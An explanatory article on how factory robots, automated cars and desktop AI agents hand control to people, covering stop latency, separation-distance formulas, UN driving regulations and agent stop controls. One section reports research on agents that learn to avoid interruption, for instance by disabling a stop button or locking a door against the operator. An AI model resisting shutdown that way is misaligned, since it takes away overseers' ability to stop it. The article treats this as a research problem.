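# Yielding control to people in shared physical and desktop workspaces

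## What it means for a machine to yield control

A machine yields control when it stops acting on shared controls, or in a shared space, so that a person can act. Factory robots, partly automated cars and AI agents that operate desktop software all have to do this because they share their workspaces with people. The three fields use different words for similar events, and the details differ a good deal.

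In a factory, a robot arm moves castings from a conveyor to a bench, and a worker reaches into its work area to free one that has jammed. The worker presses no button and may not be thinking about the robot. A scanner at the edge of the area detects the hand, and the controller has to slow or stop the arm before the arm and hand touch, within limits set by robot safety standards.

Suppose a car is steering itself within its motorway lane when the driver sees debris ahead, grips the wheel and turns it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver with steering and speed together, says the driver's steering must override the machine's. Doing so must take no more than 50 newtons of effort, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight. Turning the wheel, rather than just gripping it, shows that the driver wants to steer. These systems prompt drivers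 who let go of the wheel to take hold of it again, so a hand on the wheel may only show that the driver is attentive.

The desktop case involves a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software through the screen, pointer and keyboard. Suppose such an agent is filling in a spreadsheet when its user spots a mistake and starts typing. OpenAI's agent Codex works on the active Windows desktop and moves the pointer there, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). In that setup, the user and agent share one pointer and one keyboard focus, so the user's letters go into whichever cell the agent clicked last. Nobody gets hurt, but the sheet may now contain a mix of both sets of edits.

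### Three ways a handover starts

A takeover happens when a person assumes control from a machine, whichever of them starts it. A driver who swerves around debris starts one without a prompt from the car. Desktop agents let users do the same with a stop key. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a notice that appears when the company's Claude model begins operating a Mac, and the user can press Esc anywhere to abort the current action and regain control of the computer. Designers of such systems need to ensure that the machine quickly recognises the person's act as a takeover.

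The machine may instead ask a person to take control. This signal is called a takeover request, or a transition demand in UN vehicle rules. The takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget is how long the machine allows between the request and the point where it can no longer continue. If nobody takes over, the machine needs a fallback action, such as slowing to a stop. UN Regulation No 157, in the text hosted by the automotive information service MarkLines, provides for such a stop in cars that keep their own lane without the driver's supervision. It also requires the car to suspend any on-board display the driver is using for something other than driving as soon as the car issues the transition demand.

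In other cases the machine yields because it detects someone, as the robot arm does. OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes a desktop example in which Codex works on a Mac whose owner has left it locked. Codex briefly unlocks the Mac, covers every display, and carries out its task. If it detects local keyboard or pointer input, it relocks the Mac and will not unlock it again until the owner has done so by hand. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes the notice on the covered screen, which invites anyone present to press a key or click. OpenAI documents this automatic response only for locked use. For ordinary sessions, its guide says users can stop the task or take over at any time.

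What the person knows and wants depends on how the handover starts. A driver who grabs the wheel usually knows why. A driver answering a takeover request may have been reading a moment earlier and has to work out what is happening on the road. The worker who trips the scanner may not notice that control has shifted, and may only want to keep clear of the robot, not operate it.

### What Levels 2 and 3 ask of a driver

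The level of automation determines whether a driver may read at the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard scale, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat "must constantly supervise", according to an SAE chart (2022). At Level 3 the car does the driving. The driver need not monitor the road but must remain available to resume driving when the car issues a request, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry body. Levels 4 and 5 need no human driver while the system is engaged. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, confines Level 4 to limited service areas and extends Level 5 to all roads and conditions.

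Responsibility also changes between Levels 2 and 3. Under UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems, the driver's responsibility never transfers to the car, even while the car is steering, so a takeover transfers only the steering. At Level 3, the driving task must transfer too. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a lane-keeping system of this type as performing the driving task "instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads. A time budget matters most at Level 3 because the driver may know nothing about the traffic when the takeover begins. A Level 2 car can also alert its driver to take the wheel, but UNECE's rules make this an alert to take control immediately because they assume the driver has been watching all along.

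### The loop inside a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent works in a cycle of observing, planning and acting. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a typical version. The model receives a screenshot and requests one or more actions, such as a left click at given coordinates. The model has no direct connection to the desktop, so a separate program, which the developer writes and runs, carries out each request and sends back the results, normally with a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model requests no further action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

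How much can happen between screenshots in this loop matters most for yielding. The model detects what a user has done mainly from the next screenshot, so if the user closes a window before then, the agent's next click may land on whatever was behind it. Newer designs lengthen the gap. Anthropic's tool lets the model return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, for the program to run in order. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends going further and having the model write code to operate the interface, so that one request can contain loops and conditions. Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to check before each action in a batch, because a batch can complete a multistep operation within one turn.

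The stop control belongs in the program that carries out the actions, because that program can block the next click without consulting the model. A message to the model has to wait for its next turn. Even with the control in the program, there is some stop latency, which is the time from a person's signal to the machine's last action. One action in Anthropic's tool holds a key down for up to 300 seconds, so a program that checked for a stop signal only between actions could leave the user waiting five minutes.

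### From detection to resumption

A complete handover has six steps. The machine detects the person, decides who should act, stops, transfers control, shows who is in control, and later resumes.

Detection requires interpreting input as well as sensing it, as the example of the hand on the steering wheel shows. On a desktop, software that watches for the user's keystrokes must also tell them apart from the agent's.

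The decision then depends on arbitration, the rule that decides whose command the system carries out, or how it combines two commands. The simplest rule is that the person's command takes priority. This is called an override when the machine is still active, and UNECE explicitly lets a driver assistance system stay active while the driver overrides it. Other designs blend the inputs through shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine both help control one device, as when someone steers a robot arm with a joystick and software corrects the aim. Agents with longer tasks have more options. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) lists acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control, and notes that the agent has to allow for slow replies and for actions already underway. It also warns that passing a decision to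 a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

Stopping is harder to define for software than for a robot arm, because an agent's pointer may be still while a process it launched keeps running. This problem is worst in large groups of interacting agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which covers such groups, calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated, so that an interruption reaches those as well.

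Stopping a machine does not put a person in control of it. When a robot arm stops with its brakes locked, the worker beside it still cannot move it. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), Feng, Kim and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and made the same distinction between interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, which lets the user directly operate the environment or perform steps of the agent's work. A product can let users interrupt an agent without letting them take over.

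Showing who is in control helps prevent mode confusion, a person's false belief about what the machine is doing or who is in control. In UNECE's scheme of modes, a driver assistance system on "stand-by" is switched on but does not steer or brake, so a driver who remembers switching it on could wrongly expect it to hold the lane. The regulation requires the car to show whether the system is active or on stand-by, and to make that indication clearly different from the one for any automated driving system in the same vehicle.

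Resuming means returning control to the machine after a person has taken over. The rules for this can differ even within one regulation. After a driver brakes harder than the system was braking, UNECE bars the system from resuming its assistance until the driver takes a separate action, but after a driver overrides it with the accelerator, the system goes back to controlling the speed. Presumably, the braking rule is stricter because hard braking often means the driver saw a hazard the system had missed, and a car that sped up again by itself would undo the correction. On a desktop, the equivalent precaution is for the agent to look at the screen again, since the user may have moved or deleted what it was working on.

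### When an immediate stop is the wrong response

An instant halt is usually safe for a robot arm swinging towards someone, but it can be dangerous in a car. A car that brakes to a standstill in a fast lane puts its occupants in the path of the traffic behind, and letting go of the steering in a bend may be worse. UNECE therefore requires driver assistance to end in a way the driver can control, and to avoid a sudden loss of steering support when the car reaches the system's limits and starts to drift over a lane marking. If the driver stays unresponsive through a series of warnings, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop. On a highway, a car with the more capable lane-change features must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane first, where that is possible and safe. The system is still driving during these fallback actions, so it needs working sensors and enough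 road to keep moving for a few seconds.

Software has milder versions of the same problem. An agent that halts while writing a file can leave it incomplete, and one that halts between deleting an old record and saving its replacement leaves neither. Feng and colleagues treat it as an open design problem whether an agent should abort at once, finish the current step, or provide a safe way to roll the work back after a takeover. The same ambiguity appears in older work on emergency stops. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on kill switches for learning robots, gives such a switch two possible purposes, to freeze the system in place or to let an operator take manual control. If a robot arm has pinned someone's hand against the bench, freezing the arm keeps the hand pinned, so the person needs manual control.

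However, allowing the machine to finish its current step leaves it some discretion over when to obey, and a long or loosely defined step could postpone the stop indefinitely.

### Whether the machine will leave the stop button alone

The discussion so far assumes that the machine does not interfere with the means of stopping it. This is reasonable for an arm that repeats a fixed program, because it cannot learn to evade the scanner. However, an agent that learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward might learn to interfere. AI safety research has two terms for what people would want of such an agent. An agent is interruptible if it can be stopped and does not learn to prevent or avoid being stopped. Corrigibility is a broader disposition to accept correction, including shutdown, without resisting or manipulating people. In *Interruptibility*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky classes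 interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, likewise presents work on interruption as a new angle on corrigibility.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a human operator who can press a big red button to stop a harmful sequence of actions. If the agent expected reward from that sequence, each press reduces its reward, and over many rounds it may learn to avoid interruption, for instance by disabling the button. It can learn this without being hostile or even knowing that the button exists. In *Enter the Matrix*, an agent happens to lock a door while exploring, which keeps the operator out. The trial then runs longer and the agent earns more reward, so it becomes more likely to lock the door next time.

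An agent can also have an incentive to cause its own shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, considers the case where shutdown gives a return of 0. The agent then does better by preventing shutdown if it expects a positive return from continuing, and by causing shutdown if it expects a negative one. It is indifferent only if it expects a return of exactly zero. The paper's stated aim is therefore an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and researchers have proved that some learning algorithms already meet a formal version of this condition.

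If inspectors press a stop button a hundred times and the agent halts within a tenth of a second each time, they have measured the stop latency and shown that the mechanism works when someone presses it, but not that the agent will still let a person reach the button after months of further learning. An agent with no tendency to resist interruption may also fail to stop promptly because its software checks for the signal too rarely. Guidance on AI agents has begun to treat interruptibility as a separate topic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, separately from human oversight.

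## Detecting people near a robot and stopping in time

To protect a worker who reaches in for a jammed casting, engineers use the robot arm's stopping time to calculate how early a sensor must detect the worker's hand.

The main rules are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including its tool, workpieces and surrounding machinery. The 2025 edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that work beside people. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife. The EU listed both parts as harmonised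 standards in September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A manufacturer that follows them is now presumed to meet the requirements of EU machinery law that the standards cover.

### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO's 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, listed four kinds of collaborative operation. The new edition keeps three and treats the fourth, monitored standstill, only as a safety function of the robot, as *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* explains.

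In a monitored standstill, the robot stops when a sensor detects a person entering the shared area, but its motors stay powered. The controller checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. Because the motors are still on, the robot can resume as soon as the area is empty.

Hand-guided control lets a person move the arm by a handle, which usually has a three-position switch. The arm moves only while the person holds the switch in its middle position, so it stops if they let go or clench their hand in alarm. Arbitration determines how the controller combines the person's push with its own commands. The arm resumes automatic work after the person has let go and left the area.

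Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows as a person approaches, stops if the gap becomes too small, and speeds up again as the person moves away. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two working factory cells of this kind. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed while both are clear, slows proportionally as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field.

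Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people. Sensors in the arm detect the contact and the arm stops, but it also has to move slowly enough that the initial impact does no harm. The 2016 specification set thresholds for 29 regions of the body, according to *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*. The thresholds differ for transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that can move away, and quasi-static contact, in which it clamps one that cannot. After contact stops the arm, someone normally has to check that the person is free before restarting the robot. Both parts of the standard also cover moving an arm without drive power, which matters when the stopped arm is pinning a hand.

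These speeds can be very low. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, pressed a robot arm against a force gauge at five speeds and compared the readings with the clamping thresholds. For their task, tightening screws on an engine block, the arm could move at up to 200 mm/s near a person's thighs, 100 mm/s near the hands, and 50 mm/s near the head, compared with its top speed of 1,600 mm/s. Designers therefore often combine the two methods, letting the robot run fast while people are far away and limiting its force when they come close.

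The robot can safely resume automatically only if the sensors cover every place a person could be standing. Otherwise the cell needs a restart interlock, which keeps the robot stopped until someone has checked the area and pressed a reset button outside it.

### Working out the separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it and the person meet. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the 2016 specification:

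$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first term, $S_h$, is how far the person travels during the robot's stop latency. This latency is the reaction time, while the sensor and controller process the detection, plus the stopping time, while the arm brakes. If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

$S_r$ is the distance the robot travels during the reaction time, when it is still moving at full speed because the stop command has not yet reached the motors. The stopping distance, $S_s$, is how far the robot travels as it brakes. If it slows at a steady rate, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed.

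The intrusion allowance, $C$, is how far a body part can enter the sensing area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person ($Z_d$) and the robot ($Z_r$).

The table gives an example with assumed values, including a reaction time of 0.1 s. The second column halves both the robot's speed and its stopping time, since stopping time is proportional to speed if the arm always brakes equally hard.

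| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s, stopping in 0.3 s | Robot at 0.5 m/s, stopping in 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.15) = 0.40 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.04 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainties | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
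| **Total** | **1.19 m** | **0.79 m** |

More than half of the 1.19 m is distance the person walks. Slowing the robot saves 0.40 m, 0.24 m of it by giving the person less time to approach. But slowing it further saves less and less. The allowance, the uncertainties and the person's travel during the reaction time add up to 0.46 m, which remains however slowly the arm moves.

The formula assumes that nobody runs or falls towards the robot. It also needs a higher human speed at close range, because people can reach faster than they can walk. Bricher and Müller assume 2.0 m/s for separations below half a metre.

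In the 2025 edition, ISO puts the separation distance for this method in Annex L of Part 2. The annex is normative, so it is part of the requirements, while the 2016 document was only a technical specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and describe the specification as fully absorbed into Part 2. The equation above is in its 2016 form, so anyone designing a cell now should take the exact terms and default values from Annex L.

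A related standard, ISO 13855, sets how far a light curtain or similar device must be from a machine. Its older formula multiplied the approach speed by the total stopping time and added an intrusion allowance. According to Drives and Controls, the 2024 edition calculates the distance as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, with a minimum of 100 mm. K is the approach speed, T is the total stopping time, DDS allows for reaching past the device, and Z is a supplementary margin.

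### Measuring how long a robot takes to stop

Part 1 of ISO 10218 has a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance. In the basic test, the tester commands a stop while the arm is moving and records the time and distance the arm takes to stop completely. The result depends on the speed, the load and how far the arm is stretched out, so manufacturers typically publish figures for several values of each. The designer of a robot cell needs the figures for the worst combination that the task will involve.

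The manufacturer's figure is measured from the stop command, so it excludes the sensor's response time. Bajrami and colleagues count the scanner's response, the safety controller's cycle and the engagement of the brakes as reaction time. A designer can measure the whole chain by moving a test object into the sensing area and timing how long the arm takes to stop. Counting the brake delay in both the reaction time and the stopping time would make the distance longer than necessary, and omitting it entirely would make the distance too short.

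A camera system's delay is harder to measure because it varies from one moment to the next. Bricher and Müller had the robot controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera. The software had to detect the flash, find the person in the image and slow the robot, and they repeated this for 300 seconds with each detection method. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. A designer has to use this worst-case delay because a person can step forward at any moment.

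The 2025 edition also adds safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, as Hartmann and colleagues note. The robot's controller keeps the arm within a chosen limit, for example by slowing it down when it carries a heavy load, and the designer can use that limit in the formula. But brakes wear, so the measurements need repeating over the life of the machine.

### What each sensor misses

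Joe Falco of the US standards institute NIST told Tech Briefs that the standards leave the choice of sensor mostly to the integrator, the company that installs the robot in its work cell. His laboratory used laser scanners to detect operators' ankles.

A scanner of this type sweeps a beam across a flat plane. It detects legs reliably but misses an arm that reaches over the plane, so the intrusion allowance has to cover roughly the length of an arm. If that is 0.85 m instead of the 0.20 m in the example, the total grows from 1.19 m to 1.84 m. The beam cannot pass through objects, so a pallet or a colleague can hide someone. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) presents a system that addresses this by combining several scanners and tracking hidden areas. A scanner also cannot distinguish a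 person from a passing trolley, so it stops the robot for both.

A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts. It detects anything that breaks a beam but not a person who has already stepped through, so the restart interlock is essential. The curtain's intrusion allowance, C, depends on how close together the beams are. The older ISO 13855 formula is C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, and C and d are in millimetres. A curtain that detects a 14 mm finger needs no allowance, while one that detects only objects of 39 mm or more needs 200 mm, the value in the example.

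Cameras can distinguish people from trolleys, and some software can tell a hand from a head, but this takes time. The worst delays Bricher and Müller measured ranged from 305 milliseconds, for a method that locates a person's joints, to 812 milliseconds, for one that labels every visible part of the body. At 1.6 m/s, a person covers 0.49 m during the shorter delay and 1.30 m during the longer one, and 1.30 m is more than the separation distance in the example.

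The body-part method was slower but more accurate. Bricher and Müller compared the estimated positions with those from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on one volunteer, who stood, sat and moved about. The body-part method had a depth error of about 15 cm, compared with 21 cm for the joint method and 40 cm for a simpler detector that draws a box around the whole person. Each figure is the average offset plus one standard deviation, so individual errors will sometimes be larger. Errors could exceed half a metre when the person was more than about five metres from the camera.

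Failing to detect a person is worse than misjudging their position, because the formula has no margin for a missed detection. The whole-person detector missed the volunteer in some poses, and the joint method struggled when something partly hid the body. According to IBF Solutions, the standard by default requires a protective stop, which a sensor triggers automatically, to reach performance level d. This level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Bricher and Müller present their system as a feasibility study and say it is not ready for certification.

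Contact sensing can detect hidden people, but only after the robot has touched them. The arm in the same study was set to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. A push of 25 newtons, about the weight of a 2.5 kg bag, produces that torque 80 cm from the joint, but 10 cm from the joint it takes 200 newtons. A person caught close to a joint may therefore feel far more force before the arm stops. A sharp tool can also injure someone at a force too low to trigger the sensors, which is why the standard has separate limits for pressure.

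### The cost of needless stops

Every margin in the formula enlarges the area in which a person's presence slows or stops the robot, even if that person is only walking past. Bajrami and colleagues installed a depth camera in each of their two cells. The cameras tracked people's positions over several shifts and distinguished those working at the cell from those passing through. The software then replayed the recorded movements against protective fields of different sizes and counted the stops each would have caused.

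A large detection field lets the robot move faster because it leaves more room to stop, but passers-by often enter it and stop the robot. A small field causes fewer stops but requires the robot to brake harder or run slower, and an arm with a heavy load may be unable to brake much harder. The best size therefore depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

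In one cell the analysis supported reducing the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by an average of 9%. The detailed data are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from avoided stops. However, the study used production cells with real foot traffic, which few studies of this question do. The camera only produced a recommendation for a safety engineer to review and never controlled the robot, so a detection error could lead to a poor proposal but could not disable the scanner.

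Even so, the researchers found no other companies willing to try the system. The two that took part were reluctant to alter a safety design that had already passed its acceptance test, since any change means a new risk assessment. The paper cites a German survey that found similar reluctance. Although 75% of the integrators who responded said safety standards limit what these robots can achieve, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation.

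Bricher and Müller tested using the camera to control the robot's speed. The screw-tightening task took an average of 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner and 22.8 seconds with the body-part method, about 16% less despite the long processing delay. With no sensor to detect people, the arm had to move at its lowest speed throughout and took 35.1 seconds. The researchers attribute the gain over the scanner to the scanner's large intrusion allowance. The scanner also had to slow the arm to 50 mm/s for any approach, because it could not tell which part of the body was nearest. The test involved one person and one task, with ten runs for each method, so the time saved could be quite different elsewhere.

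A third approach is to predict the person's movement more accurately. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard monitoring causes unnecessary halts because it assumes people keep moving at a constant speed. The paper's controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur during a worst-case stop, and adjusts the robot's motion to keep that gap safe. If someone is already slowing down, the robot may not need to stop. Safety then depends on measuring acceleration accurately, which is harder than measuring position.

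### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Everything so far assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is. If an ordinary robot arm's controller fails, cutting the power applies the brakes and the arm holds its position. A two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. To stop safely, it has to keep its balance, perhaps by taking another step or lowering itself to the ground, which requires working motors and software.

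The separation distance is harder to calculate for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid working behind a light curtain. Its stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride when the stop command arrives. The robot may be walking towards the curtain, so the calculation has to add its speed to the person's. If a humanoid walked at 1.0 m/s for the full second it took to stop, it and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s would close a gap of 2.6 m. The study restricts the robot's route and speed and uses the longest stopping time measured. It presents the result as a bounded estimate, not a certified distance, because nobody has certified the robot's own part of the stopping process.

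ISO 10218 excludes hazards that come from a robot's mobility. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the rules for driverless trucks also leave out balancing robots, even though such machines were already in use. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025, titled *Robotics — Part 1*, and a committee draft a year later, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. National standards bodies can still change the committee draft substantially. It covers only the robot, and ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into workplaces.

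## Detecting a person at the wheel, mouse or keyboard

A scanner beside a robot arm only has to detect that someone is nearby. A self-driving car nearly always has someone in the driver's seat, so their presence is no reason for it to stop driving. Likewise, a desktop agent may work in one window while its user answers email in another. These systems have to detect separately whether a person is present, whether they are able to act, and whether they want control, because a signal of one may be weak evidence of the others.

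| Fact | Evidence in a car | Evidence on a desktop | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is present | Occupied seat, fastened belt | A recent key press or pointer movement | A heavy bag on the seat; a tugged mouse cable |
| Someone is able to act | Blinking, head movement, eyes on the road | Recent activity in the window that shows the agent's work | A daydreaming driver; a user who reads without touching anything |
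| Someone wants control | Turning the wheel, braking | Typing or clicking where the agent is working | A knee against the wheel; a bumped mouse |

A sleeping driver is present but cannot act, while a driver watching a film may be able to act but not want to.

### Steering torque, pedals, hands and eyes

Cars with electric power steering usually measure the driver's effort with a torque sensor in the steering column. The sensor contains a short bar that twists slightly when the driver's hands and the rest of the steering push in different directions. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre, so a 10-newton pull on the rim of a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m produces 1.9 newton-metres. A large, sustained torque suggests that the driver wants to turn, while a small, fluctuating one suggests only that hands are resting on the wheel.

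Steering torque is weak evidence that a driver is holding the wheel. A driver who holds it lightly on a straight road may produce almost no torque, while a weight hung from the rim produces some. Some cars therefore have electrodes under the rim's cover that detect the change in capacitance when a hand touches it. These can detect a light grip, but they cannot tell whether the driver is about to steer or only resting a hand on the wheel.

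Pedal sensors measure how far or how hard the driver presses. Pedal and steering inputs are good evidence that a takeover has begun, but they come too late to show whether the driver is ready for one. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that such measures typically capture behaviour after the driver has regained control. Cameras can provide evidence of readiness before the takeover.

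A driver-monitoring camera usually sits near the instruments or on the steering column and uses infrared light so it works at night. Its software finds the face and estimates which way the head is pointing and, if the pupils are visible, where the eyes are looking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) told the US regulator that performance varies with the lighting and that eyewear can interfere. If sunglasses hide the pupils, the software has to rely on the direction of the head, which hardly changes when someone glances down at a phone.

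Cameras may also need time to adjust to a new driver. A Council of the EU text containing rules on distraction warnings allows a system up to a minute of driving at 20 km/h or more to calibrate itself and begin measuring the driver's state. The rules mainly apply when a person is driving. Manufacturers may design the warning to turn off when another system does all the driving and has its own suitable driver monitoring.

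A document hosted by the European Commission distinguishes visual, manual and cognitive distraction. A camera can detect when a driver looks away from the road, and electrodes can detect when the driver's hands leave the wheel, but both may miss a driver who stares ahead while thinking about work. Heart rate and skin conductance can change even when a driver's visible behaviour does not, according to research reviewed by Azimi and colleagues.

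Whether a driver is able to take over depends partly on what the road demands, which even a perfect measure of the driver's state would leave out. In their own simulator experiment, Azimi and colleagues gave drivers no extra task, a conversation or a memory task, and then confronted them with a pedestrian or a crash scene. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the extra task did. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable with pedestrians, and faster and steadier at crash scenes.

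Cameras matter more when a car lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, because the car loses a continuous source of evidence about the driver just when attention may be falling. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, from the European Transport Safety Council, an advocacy group, criticises UN rules that permit hands-free driving while the driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does. It argues that people become less attentive as such systems become more capable.

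### When a driver counts as available

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, sets separate tests for the driver's presence and availability. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

To consider the driver available, the car needs at least two kinds of evidence from the last 30 seconds, each indicating availability on its own. The regulation's examples are input to a control that only the driver uses, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. Without this evidence, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

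Suppose a driver blinks, shifts in the seat and then loses consciousness. Those movements may count as evidence that the driver is available for up to 30 seconds, and the warning may last another 15, so up to 45 seconds can pass before the takeover request. At 130 km/h the car covers about 1.6 km in that time. The car is still driving itself, so the delay is less alarming than in a car that needs supervision, but nobody may be available if the system fails then. The 30 seconds is a maximum, and manufacturers have to justify the interval they choose.

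Requiring two kinds of evidence makes the check harder to fool. It can also produce false alarms, because the car must warn the driver whenever it can monitor fewer than two kinds. If dark sunglasses hid both blinking and eye closure, a driver who sat still for half a minute would get a warning while wide awake.

A driver can count as available without looking at the road. Someone watching a film on the car's display still blinks and moves normally, and the regulation allows such activities until the takeover request. The regulation has a separate test for attentiveness, which the driver passes by looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or directing their head movements mainly towards driving. The car applies this test when someone touches the controls, to determine whether they mean to take over.

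### What counts as an override

To override the car's steering, a driver has to exceed a threshold that combines force with duration. The regulation requires a "reasonable threshold" that prevents unintentional override and varies with factors including the driver's attentiveness, but it gives no figures. Presumably a driver who is watching the road can override with a lighter push than one who is looking at a phone. UNECE's 50-newton limit for driver assistance instead stops manufacturers from making an intentional override too hard.

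The table sets out how the car responds to different inputs, provided that each is strong enough to count as deliberate.

| What the driver does | What the car does | Does automated driving end? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the wheel and turns it | Gives the driver's steering priority | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the car, while holding the wheel | Gives the driver's braking priority | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the car, with no hands on the wheel | Gives the driver's braking priority and issues a takeover request | No |
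| Switches on the indicator | Issues a takeover request | No |
| Takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road, with no takeover request | Continues driving | No |
| Takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road, in response to a takeover request | Hands over control | Yes |

Under the braking rules, if a driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car lets them brake but keeps steering and asks them to take over. Ending automated driving at that point would leave nobody steering. Pressing the accelerator while holding the wheel can also end automated driving.

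Taking hold of the wheel is stronger evidence that the driver is taking control when it follows a takeover request, because the request calls for that action. Without a request, the driver could be gripping the wheel out of habit or while stretching.

The off switch has its own protection against accidental use. The regulation suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. When the driver switches the system off, the car also has to ensure that they have control of the steering, for instance by checking that they are holding the wheel.

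The car may reduce or suppress even a deliberate input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. The regulation's introduction nevertheless says that the driver can override the system at any time. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a UK proposal from May 2026 to change "override" to "deactivate" there. The words describe different events, since a driver who brakes without holding the wheel overrides the car's speed control but does not deactivate the system.

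An on-board recorder has to log each suppressed input, each override that ends automated driving, and the reason for each takeover request, including driver unavailability. In principle, investigators could use these logs to estimate how often cars get driver input or availability wrong, but they would need video or interviews to learn what each driver intended.

### Gaze in the new automated-driving regulation

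In June 2026 a UNECE forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185, which was still a draft in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

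One of the draft's criteria is whether the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area". An April proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have the accompanying guidance divide this area into the windscreen, the left and right windows, the inside and outside mirrors, and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the traffic, the user might need to have looked at only one of these zones or at several. For example, a driver taking over just before a lane change would have good reason to check a mirror as well as the road ahead.

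The new list is broader than the attentiveness test in Regulation 157, whose definition of gaze covers only the road ahead and the mirrors. Including the instruments is sensible if they display the takeover request, but a glance at them is weak evidence that the driver has seen the traffic. Requiring glances at several zones would address this.

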